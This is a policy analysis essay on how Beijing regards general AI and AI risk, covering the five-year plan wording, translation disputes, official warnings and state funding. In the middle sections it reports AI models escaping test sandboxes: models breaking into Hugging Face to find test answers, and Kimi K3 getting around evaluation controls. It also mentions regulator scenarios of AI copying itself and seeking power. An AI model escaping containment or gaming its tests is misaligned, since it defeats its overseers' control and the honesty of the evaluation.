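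Articles carry much less authority, even in official newspapers. In January 2025 the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, ran an essay that a user of the forum LessWrong translated as *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. According to the translator's notes, it appeared on page 7, in a column on "intelligentized warfare" that had passed 70 instalments by April 2023. Editors check such articles against Party and military positions, so the essay is evidence that writers are allowed to discuss AGI there, but it is poor evidence that the military has a policy on AGI.

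Even a high-ranking document binds officials more tightly on some points than on others. The Chinese government's 15th Five-Year Plan (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*) requires officials to assign responsibility for each binding target (约束性指标) and for tasks in public services, the environment and security. For expected targets (预期性指标) and industrial development, the government commits only to creating favourable policies, institutions and laws. Most AI policy is industrial development, so an AI goal can appear in the country's main plan without any official being responsible for it.

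Officials know that their superiors will ask about a phrase that keeps appearing in major policy statements. China Electronics News (2026), an industry newspaper, traces "deepen and expand AI+" (深化拓展“人工智能+”) from the Party's annual economic conference in December 2025 to the government's work report and the five-year plan, both in March 2026.

The most useful check on a statement is what it requires officials to deliver. A governor whose province must reach a certain adoption rate by 2030 has a target he can miss, while a call to "attach importance" to something sets no measurable target.

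### 2017: a research topic inside an industrial plan

The State Council sent its 2017 *New Generation AI Development Plan* (新一代人工智能发展规划) to every province and ministry. The plan's opening lines state the aim of building a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) in AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing has always been content to follow.

The plan also contains the Chinese term for general AI. Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, quotes its reference to "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论). He also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the term, which his quotation contradicts. The phrase describes a topic for mathematical research, not a commitment to build general AI.

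The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* summarises the plan's main goals as matching competitors by 2020, leading the world in some AI fields by 2025 and becoming the primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. DigiChina's *Translation* of the industry ministry's follow-up action plan for 2018 to 2020 shows that it concentrated on bringing AI into manufacturing. Xi (2026) said in a Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, that the core industries of China's "smart economy" had passed 1 trillion yuan. If the two categories match, China reached its 2030 figure without AGI, about four years early.

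The four translators who worked on the 2017 plan for DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, came away with three different views of it. According to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, one view was that the plan was a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", and another was that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its authors. Both views are reasons not to assume that the leadership wanted every research topic the plan lists.

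### 2023: the Politburo adopts the term

The official summary of a Politburo meeting in late April 2023 promoted general AI for the first time, according to Heide in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. The Politburo wrote that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence" (要重视通用人工智能发展), and that officials should build an environment for innovation and take care to prevent risks.

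The issuer could hardly be more senior, but the instruction is weak. It sets no date or number, names no responsible ministry, and uses the same verb, 重视 ("attach importance to"), for both developing general AI and preventing its risks. It matters because others responded quickly. Within weeks the Beijing city government had issued two documents on general AI, one of which called the need for computing power "urgent" (紧迫). The city planned a partnership between Alibaba's cloud company and a local supercomputing centre to pool and subsidise computing capacity, and hoped to use more capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. It set up a data partnership with nine initial members. It also wanted research on basic theories of reasoning and on other routes to general AI.

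Most of these measures would help companies that train large models. The timing also suggests that the Politburo had such models in mind, since it met five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That summer Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, suggested that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", in a speech covered by CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. The Politburo may have meant little more than that China should take systems like ChatGPT seriously. That would still have been a real change, since Heide notes that earlier national documents rarely mentioned general systems.

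### What 通用人工智能 means

The dispute over how to translate 通用人工智能 begins with its first two characters. 通用 means "general" or "for common use", and 人工智能 means AI. In *论通用人工智能之"通"*, a Chinese journal article on the word "general" in this term, Yan writes that the word can distinguish this kind of AI from specialised AI (专用人工智能), which works only in a particular field. It can also express the aim of resembling human intelligence. A Chinese official can use the term without specifying which meaning is intended, but an English translator has to choose between "general-purpose AI" and "AGI".

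In 2023 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran an article that used "general AI" in both senses. It contrasted general AI with specialised AI, which favours the reading "general-purpose". But it also called general AI "strong AI", a common name for machines with minds like ours, which favours "AGI". A selective quotation from the article can therefore support either reading.

Industry usage supports the modest translation. In June 2024, China Electronics News (2024) wrote that AI had entered a stage of 通用人工智能 "represented by large models" (以大模型为代表). An April 2025 slide deck by CCID (2025), a Chinese electronics and information industry research institute, uses the term for an industry and illustrates its growth with the large language model market. Neither use would make sense if the term meant AGI. The translator of CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*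 chose "general purpose" because Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human cognition.

The rule does not fit that interview well, however. "General-purpose AI" may be what most Chinese writers mean, but the speaker, Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants to build something with human-like understanding. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reports his account of Tong Tong, a simulated child who began in a small room with toys on a desktop. His team then gave her an apartment, parents, a younger brother and a kindergarten, and finally a town where she has to work out whom to approach about a problem. Zhu complains that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise funds.

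Other evidence favours the stronger meaning. The *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that explains the Party's economic policy, quoted the Politburo's 2023 statement and defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". A general-purpose tool needs universality but not necessarily autonomy or creativity. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* describes the state investing in large language models while pursuing other paths to general AI, some modelled on the brain. CSET has therefore published both translations, and its translator's note refers readers to a study led by William Hannas, who thinks Chinese and American researchers have the same goal.

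Chinese scholars have not agreed on what general AI means either. Liu's *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* finds that technical writing on the subject lacks a consistent definition or standard of measurement. Geopolitechs adds that even people within a single company often do not share a definition, so a founder's remarks may be only a personal view.

It can help to replace 通用人工智能 with "large models" in a sentence and see whether it still makes sense. The wording in the June 2024 article does, since AI had entered a stage represented by large models. The Politburo's 2023 instruction does too, because attaching importance to the development of large models was a sensible request that spring. If the substitution produces nonsense, the writer probably has some future system in mind, though not necessarily AGI in the American sense, let alone AGI within a few years.

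### 2025: a study session and an adoption target

On 25 April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, which CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* identifies as the first on the subject since 2018. At these sessions an outside expert, in this case Xi'an Jiaotong University professor Zheng Nanning, leads a discussion in front of the country's top officials. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* explains that the choice of topic can signal what those officials consider important.

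The title of the official summary, *坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展*, includes the phrase "highlight an orientation towards application" (突出应用导向). Johnson does not quote this phrase and relies instead on 占领先机、赢得优势, which he translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "decisive". 先机 is an early opening or a head start, so "get in early and win an advantage" would be closer. The difference matters because "decisive" brings to mind the "decisive strategic advantage" of American debates.

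Some evidence supports Johnson's reading. Xi also said that winning this advantage requires breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, which goes beyond a plan to adopt other people's inventions. He told officials to use the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制) and to concentrate their forces on high-end chips and basic software. The summary therefore contains the language of a state-led race, but Xi applied it to components for which China depends on foreigners, not to reaching a given level of intelligence.

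Four months later, the leadership turned its interest in application into numerical targets. The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), its guidance on the AI+ initiative, set adoption targets of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 (普及率超90%) for "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" (新一代智能终端、智能体等应用). The State Council addressed the document to every provincial government and every ministry.

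Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, calls these goals aspirational and says they signal to Party officials and companies where to direct their efforts. Local governments have responded to the signal. In July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal People's Government copied the 90% figure into its own AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), and added a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the city's core smart-economy industries. Chongqing officials now have a figure to report against, whatever the State Council intended.

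Johnson argues that the AI+ guidance "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". But a city could reach the 90% target with phones, cars and customer-service agents that run on today's models, so the target isn't evidence that Beijing expected further progress in AI. The guidance does open with the hope of a "revolutionary leap in productive forces" (生产力革命性跃迁) and deep changes in the relations of production. These are very large claims for a Marxist party, and they count against the idea that Beijing sees AI as a minor industrial upgrade. But they are claims about the economy that a leadership could also make about electricity, so they don't show that Beijing expects general AI.

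### Twelve characters in the five-year plan

The plan that China adopted in March 2026 has 62 chapters, including one on computing power, algorithms and data. A sentence in that chapter encourages work on several techniques, including agents and embodied intelligence, and ends with a twelve-character clause about general AI, 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for general AI").

Its verb is more revealing than its length. The table compares it with other instructions in the same plan.

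| Subject | Wording in the plan | Meaning | Number attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development spending | 年均增长7%以上 | Grow by at least 7% a year on average | Yes |
| Life expectancy | 提高到80岁 | Raise to 80 years | Yes |
| Chips and other core technologies | 采取超常规措施 | Take extraordinary measures to reach decisive breakthroughs | No |
| Basic theory and core technology of AI | 加快突破 | Speed up breakthroughs | No |
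| Very large AI computing clusters | 论证建设 | Study the case for building them | No |
| General AI | 探索发展路径 | Explore development paths | No |
| Spring and autumn school holidays | 探索推行 | Explore introducing them | No |

Officials use 探索 ("explore") for things they may want but have not committed to, from school holidays to data centres abroad. The written goals in the plan's third chapter also include figures for unemployment, carbon emissions, air quality and the grain harvest, but none for AI. Judging by the wording, the Chinese state treats chipmaking as an emergency and general AI as a research question.

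Under the substitution test, the clause becomes "explore development paths for large models", which would be an odd instruction in 2026, when Chinese companies had been selling large models for years. The next sentence of the plan uses a different term, 通用大模型 ("general large models"), for existing systems that the government wants to develop alongside industry-specific ones. The drafters apparently had something beyond current models in mind, so "general-purpose AI" is probably too weak a translation of this clause, even if it suits most Chinese writing.

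In 2023 the Beijing city government wrote of "exploring new paths" to general AI (探索通用人工智能新路径), by which it meant embodied and brain-inspired systems. The national plan uses nearly the same phrase, right after mentioning embodied intelligence. A likely reading is that the central government has endorsed research into the kind of alternatives to large language models that Zhu has long advocated. On that reading, the clause is evidence of an interest in general AI, but not of a belief that adding computing power to today's models will soon produce it.

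Specialists still translate the Chinese term differently. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that the plan promotes exploring "artificial general intelligence". Johanna Costigan, an independent writer who co-edited the forum, prefers "general-purpose AI" and says this is as close as the plan comes to mentioning AGI. Trivium China describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, but the same term was already in the 2017 plan, so anyone who translates it as AGI only in 2026 needs to explain what changed. The best explanation, suggested by the substitution test, is that the term described a branch of theory in 2017 and describes something to develop in 2026.

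Costigan also notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets the year's tasks, did not mention general AI. She infers that policymakers see it as a longer-term goal that belongs in a five-year plan but is not urgent enough for the annual report. Her inference is reasonable, because ministries and provinces act on the annual tasks first. The clause in the five-year plan could still have practical effects, because the government promises its major tasks and projects priority for central funds. Researchers seeking money for general AI can now cite the national plan.

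Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan, and concludes that AI has become central for China's leadership. His conclusion is sound, and most of the rest of the plan supports it. But some readers will wrongly take the 52 mentions as a sign that Beijing is racing towards AGI, or the single mention of general AI as proof that it isn't interested.

A word count gives the clause on general AI the same weight as an instruction to open more university courses in AI. A policy of adoption would also produce a high total, since a technology that the government wants in every hospital, school and factory will come up in the chapters on each. A search for 人工智能 misses agents (智能体), embodied intelligence (具身智能) and large models (大模型), because none of those terms contains it. The starting point is low because China adopted the earlier plan before ChatGPT existed,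 when most governments said little about AI.

A single mention can also matter more than it seems. Ben Murphy of CSET notes in the same forum that the 2021 plan mentioned commercial spaceflight once, in passing. By 2026 it was one of ten new industries the government wanted to develop, and it had its own national plan. China can also exceed its plans, as it did with solar power. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University says that China's clean-energy plans tend to promise too little and that events dramatically overtook the 2021 plan. China added about 950 gigawatts of solar capacity over the following five years.

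These cases show that twelve characters could be the start of something large, but not that this is likely, since many passing mentions must lead nowhere without anyone writing about them. A stronger sign would be a later document that gives the clause a responsible ministry, a budget and a date. Such a commitment would most naturally appear in the more detailed national plans for priority fields that the government intends to issue alongside the main one.

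### After the plan: *Qiushi* and Shanghai

Two prominent texts from the following months repeat the language of AI+. One is *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), published in the Party journal *Qiushi* in May 2026 and written by Yu Xiaohui, who heads a government research academy for information technology. It opens with the leadership's requests to carry out AI+ in full and seize the "commanding heights in AI industrial applications" (人工智能产业应用制高点), and lists none about general AI.

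Yu nevertheless writes that AI is moving from "passive training" towards "self-evolution" (自主进化), and that since 2024 the time between versions of the best models has shrunk from months to weeks. He concludes that leading Chinese teams can often match or overtake rivals on key technologies within one or two of these cycles, whereas many American researchers would conclude that the leader is about to pull away. If the leadership shares his view, news of faster progress in American labs might not alarm it much.

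Xi gave his most prominent statement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) notes that this was the first time Xi had attended the conference in person. He did not use the term 通用人工智能 (general AI). He placed AI alongside the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and said it should be a "trusted tool" (可信工具) for humanity that always stays under human control.

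In the same speech, Xi also asked, as one of the questions of the age, how people should live with machines "when machines begin to think" (当机器开始思考). The official English version, "How to get along with thinking machines?", loses the sense of something just beginning. The question was rhetorical, Xi was addressing foreign guests, and he did not say how capable the machines would become, or when. An American who expects AGI could therefore be wrong to take the Chinese wording as a sign that Xi does too.

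His audience explains much of the rest. Xi was presenting China as a generous partner for developing countries and launching a new international AI organisation in Shanghai, so he had little reason to talk about winning a race. Officials will have to deliver his specific commitments, which were 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with six groups of countries and a weather-warning system for 30 states.

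## How to read official warnings about AI danger

A government that fears losing control of AI must think AI powerful enough to escape control is possible. China's official warnings may therefore reveal beliefs that its five-year plan leaves vague. Whether the warnings are sincere also matters in Washington. Thompson often hears Americans argue that the United States can't slow AI development unless China does, and that China won't. That argument would be weaker if Beijing sincerely feared the technology.

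Governments plan for many disasters that they do not expect soon. In September 2024 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, oversaw an AI safety framework that allows for the possibility that future AI might copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. Reuters concluded, in a report in The Straits Times, that the authorities consider an escape from human control serious enough to plan for. This suggests that they think such an AI is possible, but it doesn't show whether they expect it in five years or in fifty. If Beijing had "woken up" in the American sense, it would expect such an AI soon.

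### Three fears behind the warnings

Official warnings express at least three fears, often in the same text. One is that AI systems will act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. Another is that people will use AI to undermine the Party, for example with fake videos and political rumours. A third is that a foreign government with better AI will use it against China. Today's deepfakes and hacking tools already justify worrying about rumours or American cyberattacks, so a minister can worry about both without expecting AGI. A warning that AI itself could threaten humanity is better evidence of that expectation, because it only makes sense for systems far more powerful than today's.

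The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), can refer to different AI dangers. In September 2026 Li Zhengwei, a journalist at the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, applied it to AI agents with wide access to computer systems. Li worried that human criminals could exploit these agents to break into other systems, and called this an "extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险). The regulator's May 2026 guidelines on agents list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. An English headline about China fearing "loss of control" could be based on either text, though neither is about a machine with aims of its own.

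### January: a scientist in the *People's Daily*

On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily* ran an interview headlined with the question of why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Its commentator Peng Fei spoke to Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. China Daily published English excerpts a month later as *Superintelligence development* (2026).

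Zeng argued that a superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and might become conscious, so people could not follow much of its thinking. Even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could be catastrophic, because its abilities would magnify the error. Developers now teach models values largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Zeng expected this method to fail on a superintelligence. He hoped such a system might develop empathy and a morality of its own, and thought it better to "slow down a bit" and make the technology safe first.

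This is fear of runaway AI, and it appeared in the Party's main newspaper. But Zeng described AGI differently, as an "information processing tool" that approaches or reaches human-level intelligence and has broad uses. An official could agree with the whole interview and still want China to build AGI quickly. In the excerpts, Zeng also didn't say when superintelligence might arrive.

The views were his own, and *China Daily* printed a disclaimer saying it did not necessarily share them. He repeated them in July at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reports that he said there that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always existed. The interview is therefore better evidence of what the *People's Daily* was willing to print than of what the leadership had concluded.

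The Party press also printed the opposite view. In June the theory magazine *Red Flag Manuscript* ran an essay by Yang Jianlei, who wrote that AI was neither mysterious "digital life" nor a separate mind. He listed panic about machines replacing people among the misunderstandings that could lead to strategic misjudgement (战略误判). The editors presented his essay as one of three expert views for readers' reference. Readers would need a reason to treat Zeng's interview, but not Yang's essay, as Beijing's position.

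### July and August: an American accident

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to a commentary signed Zhong Yan on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, the researchers had relaxed the usual safety limits to measure how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, but still barred direct access to the internet. The models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke in to look for it. Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's office for the answers.

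Zhong cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sided with the growing number of people who call the risk real. In its own commentary on Xi's Shanghai speech, published only five days earlier, *Qiushi*'s website had listed the dangers as biased algorithms, information bubbles and the misuse of data. The accident seems to have brought runaway AI into the discussion. It also changed what readers can infer from such warnings, since after July a writer could fear losing control of AI because of models that already existed.

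Both Zhong and Meng Fanzhe, a *People's Daily* commentator, used the accident to make a case for China. Zhong blamed Washington, which in his view leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety, and he rejected any suggestion that people should stop developing the technology. Meng wrote in August that the safety limits on several closed models had kept them from helping with the investigation. Hugging Face's engineers had instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Meng also praised open models, China's proposals for governing AI and the new international organisation that Beijing had promoted.

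This shows that the warnings were useful to Beijing whether or not anyone there was afraid. It doesn't prove that they were insincere, since a writer can exploit a danger he also believes in. Coverage of Chinese accidents would be a better test of sincerity. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. An equally frank commentary on that case in *Qiushi* would not improve China's image and would be much harder to explain as diplomacy.

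### September: alarm in America

On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that developers grow modern AI more than they design it, and that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring it well enough to keep expanding at full speed for long. That week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes his charge that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". It also quotes a reply from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

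Chinese readers heard about this within days. The *Global Times*, a Party-owned tabloid, relayed the Anthropic researchers' fears under a headline about a "doomsday warning", which David Cowhig translated on his blog. The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) was more dramatic, telling readers in *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) that humanity was quite possibly losing its understanding and control of AI. An essayist on the business site Huxiu noted that Silicon Valley has a motive to pose as the only guardian of a dangerous technology, but took the warnings seriously because they came from people who build the models, people responsible for making them safe and people who had quit.

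The *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI down as a "Cold War" tactic, according to The Straits Times. The attack is consistent with disbelief in the danger of AI, but we would also expect it from people who believed in the danger and suspected that a slowdown would preserve the American lead.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) gives an example of that combination from inside DeepSeek. Liu Shengyu, a researcher there, wrote in a widely shared post that AI would probably match or surpass him at his own speciality within six months to a year. He imagined a future in which a few companies control most resources and everyone else has only weak AI. He concluded that the most advanced AI should be cheap and open to all, and he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Liu speaks for neither DeepSeek nor the government. Censorship also filters what is published in China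 about AI's dangers, and Liu broke off one passage because he feared it would not get past the censors.

Smith concluded that the world still needed to make China "properly scared". On the same day, Reuters described the Chinese state as already preparing. Both can be right, because a regulator can write an escape scenario into its guidance long before the country's leaders worry about it.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

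China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risk on 13 September, during the American alarm. Chen runs the country's main intelligence agency, so he ranks far above any commentator. He wrote in 中国网信, a government magazine on internet affairs. Caixin reported that his stated aim was to carry out the five-year plan's reforms to national security.

The first risk Chen listed was to political security. He wrote that AI products had more than 500 million users in China by June, and that hostile forces were using fake audio, video and text to spread rumours cheaply and in bulk, threatening the country's political system and ideology. The second was cyberattack, and he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking a new stage in which AI fights AI. The other risks he listed were espionage and leaks, foreign technology monopolies,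 disruption to how society is governed, and a transformation of warfare.

In a column in The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke pointed out that Chen's essay does not mention human extinction. The closest it comes to runaway AI is a risk about governing society, where Chen worried about opaque algorithms, poisoned data and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for automated decisions. He mainly feared people using AI against the Party, and what foreigners with better AI could do to China.

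Chen's essay does not show that the leadership as a whole dismisses runaway AI. A security minister's job is to look for enemies, and the science ministry might have listed different dangers. The essay is more informative about Harry Krejsa's question of why China tolerates the American lead. Chen wrote that the latest American models seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and that whoever has the better algorithms for sensing, judging and striking will hold the initiative on the battlefield. A government that shared his view would have reason to worry about being behind, even if it had never considered an intelligence explosion.

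### What Beijing and Washington agreed

Reuters expected AI to feature prominently in talks between the US and Chinese governments later in September. By then Donald Trump had started to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that on 26 September the Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects" the change and "attaches importance" to it. This polite reply to another government's choice of words commits Beijing to nothing, because the ministry can respect a term without adopting it or accepting the forecast behind it.

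jacquesthibs compares the two governments' accounts of Xi and Trump's meeting on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. What we know about the guardrails therefore comes mostly from American descriptions of a future plan, which are weak evidence of what Xi believes.

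Official statements about military AI are more definite, but officials can make them without expecting AGI. A general who considered AI unreliable software would want a person in charge just as much as one who feared a superintelligence. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Sun Lei, China's deputy representative at the United Nations, urged governments to be careful with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

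### November: *Qiushi* on human survival

On 16 November, three days before that meeting, *Qiushi* published the warning that comes closest to American fears. The article described how, in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, it did not call for slowing AI down.

The Chinese term in the article was 智能爆发. Some Chinese readers take it loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, because 爆发 is also used for volcanic eruptions and epidemics. The more literal word for an explosion is 爆炸. Yu Huashen, a columnist on the website Sina Finance, had used 智能爆炸 in August for a future in which automated researchers make ten years of progress in one year or less. The journal's editors could have used that term but did not. Still, the rest of the warning fits the stronger meaning better, because a mere burst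 of progress would not explain why AI should acquire its own goals or endanger humanity.

Matt Sheehan calls the article's language on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. These readings can both be correct, because Sheehan is describing how strong the words are and where they appeared. He could be right about both even if the Politburo never discussed the article.

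Much of the idea had already appeared in official publications. When the Cyberspace Administration expanded its framework in September 2025, it added a scenario in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later linked the framework to risks that threaten human survival. In November the outlet changed. The regulator's framework is for people who build and supervise AI, while the Party uses *Qiushi* to tell officials in every field what to think about.

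The timing suggests a diplomatic purpose, since an alarming article helps present Xi as a responsible partner just before he meets an American president. But an article meant mainly for Americans would more naturally have appeared in English, under the foreign ministry's name. It may also have been meant to show officials at home why Xi was discussing AI safety with a rival. If the leadership shares the fear expressed in the journal, the language should reappear in documents that bind officials and give them duties, such as a Politburo statement or a national law.

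### How much a warning should change an observer's mind

A warning's value as evidence depends on how often a government that did not believe it would publish it anyway. As a made-up example, imagine 1,000 governments that look like China's from outside. In 300 of them, the leaders expect that AI capable of escaping human control will exist within a decade, and in the other 700 they do not. Suppose 60% of the 300 governments whose leaders expect this, or 180, publish a warning about human survival in a given year.

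Suppose that 300 of 1,000 governments are convinced that AI is dangerous, and that 180 of those 300 publish a warning. If governments had no other reason to publish one, perhaps 5% of the 700 unconvinced governments, or 35, would still do so. Then 180 of the 215 warnings would be sincere, so an observer who saw one should raise the estimate that the leaders are convinced from 30% to about 84%. Now suppose that warnings also embarrass American companies and help to win friends at the United Nations, so that 40% of the unconvinced governments, or 280, publish one. Then only 180 of the 460 warnings would be sincere, and the observer's estimate should rise only to about 39%.

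Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only to the extent that officials decided on them independently. Under the second set of assumptions, three independent warnings would raise the estimate to about 59%. If a propaganda department ordered all three for one campaign, the second and third would add nothing and the estimate would stay at 39%. The July and August commentaries both followed the same American accident and made similar arguments for China, so together they count for little more than one. The *Qiushi* article deserves more weight than either because its main audience is the Party, but its timing makes it much weaker evidence than the warning in the 84% case.

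Rules that burden Chinese companies are harder to explain as publicity. The May guidelines require developers of agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. But a government that doubted the danger of runaway AI would also want such rules, to protect its networks from hackers. A rule that made sense only against runaway AI would be much stronger evidence that Beijing takes very powerful AI seriously. Examples include a compulsory test of whether a new model can copy itself, or a limit on letting models train their successors. Even then, Beijing's concern could lead it to spend either more or less on building very powerful AI.

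## How to compare the money

The state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan for AI, or $28 billion a year over five years, according to ChinaTalk. The four American companies in the Brookings count announced $650 billion for 2026. The Chinese figure is about 4% of the American one, so a reader could easily conclude that Beijing is making a small fraction of the effort it would make if it understood the stakes.

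The arithmetic is right, but the two sums are different kinds of money. The bank's trillion yuan is finance for other people's projects, and not all of it is for AI models. It includes loans, which borrowers repay, and insurance, which costs the bank little unless it has to pay claims, as well as shares, bonds and leasing. The $650 billion is what four companies intend to spend themselves, mainly on data centres and the chips inside them. The 4% leaves out capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets) by their Chinese counterparts, such as Alibaba and Tencent. Adding that spending to the bank's total could count some money twice, because if Alibaba built a data centre with a Bank of China loan, the same yuan would appear in both figures.

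A fair comparison matches state money with state money and company money with company money. It also has to separate announced funding from money paid out, loans from equity (shares in a company), and spending on frontier models from spending on chips, robots and AI adoption.

### How the Chinese state pays

Much of the state's money reaches AI companies through government guidance funds, which buy shares in companies in industries the government favours. The funds get their capital from tax revenue, land sales, state-owned companies and state banks, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of research on these funds. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts the funds' total capital at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024, across all industries. This is committed capital, the amount the funds have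 registered, and investors may not have paid all of it in.

National funds rarely choose companies themselves. A venture fund that Beijing launched in 2025 invests in three regional funds, which invest in smaller funds usually run by private managers. Each layer adds its own conditions. The national fund may be willing to wait 15 or 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five and want results before they leave, often investment in their own city. Private managers also want to be able to sell their stakes. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals require the company to buy the investor out, with interest, if it misses a target such as a stock-market listing. Equity on those terms is much like a loan, so it suits a robot maker with something to sell better than a laboratory that may need a decade of research.

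State banks lend on a larger scale. Besides the Bank of China's programme, there are the policy banks, which exist to finance the government's priorities. Caixin Global's *Beijing Bets on New Policy Tool to Bolster Emerging Sector Investment* (2025) describes a 500 billion yuan ($70 billion) instrument for them to fund several emerging sectors, including AI, with a portion reserved for private companies.

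Local governments also give subsidies, such as cheap land, cheap power or compute vouchers. A voucher pays part of the bill when a company rents computing power from an approved data centre. Suppose a city issues 100 million yuan of vouchers, each covering 30% of a bill. If companies use them all, they will buy about 333 million yuan of computing. If they use only half, the city will spend 50 million. An official could truthfully announce any of these three figures.

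The table lists the main national programmes.

| Programme | Headline size | Period | Average per year | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI fund (January 2025) | 60 billion yuan ($8.4 billion) | 13 years | $0.6 billion | Shares in companies across the AI industry |
| Third semiconductor "Big Fund" (2024) | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | Many years | Not clear | Shares in makers of chips and chipmaking equipment |
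| National venture fund (2025) | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), meant to attract 1 trillion | 20 years | $0.7 billion, or $7 billion with the money it attracts | Shares in start-ups in many industries |
| Bank of China programme (January 2025) | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) | 5 years | $28 billion | Loans, shares and other finance for the AI industry |
| Policy-bank instrument (2025) | 500 billion yuan ($70 billion) | Not clear | Not clear | Finance for emerging sectors |
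| National data-centre network (draft, 2026) | 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | 5 years | $59 billion | Data centres and the links between them |

Adding up the column would give a meaningless total because some of the money would be counted twice. Cao (2025) reported in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, when the industry ministry gave details of the national AI fund, that part of its money came from the third Big Fund. Bank loans could also overlap with the data-centre network figure, since they could help to pay for the network. Dollar figures vary too, with 60 billion yuan given as $8.2 billion in some reports and $8.4 billion in others, such as Newsmax (2025).

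The venture fund's headline figure is much larger than the state's own contribution. In March 2025, Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* gave its size as $138 billion, which was the amount the planning agency hoped to raise over 20 years from local governments and private firms. The national fund holds about a tenth as much. Cities use the same method. *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund* (Song, 2026) reports that the city's 20 billion yuan AI fund relies on a "small investment" by the city to attract "large capital" from the private sector. The fund is meant to make Guangzhou a centre for models built for particular industries, so it is a bet on adoption and offers little evidence about investment at the frontier.

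### From the announcement to the payment

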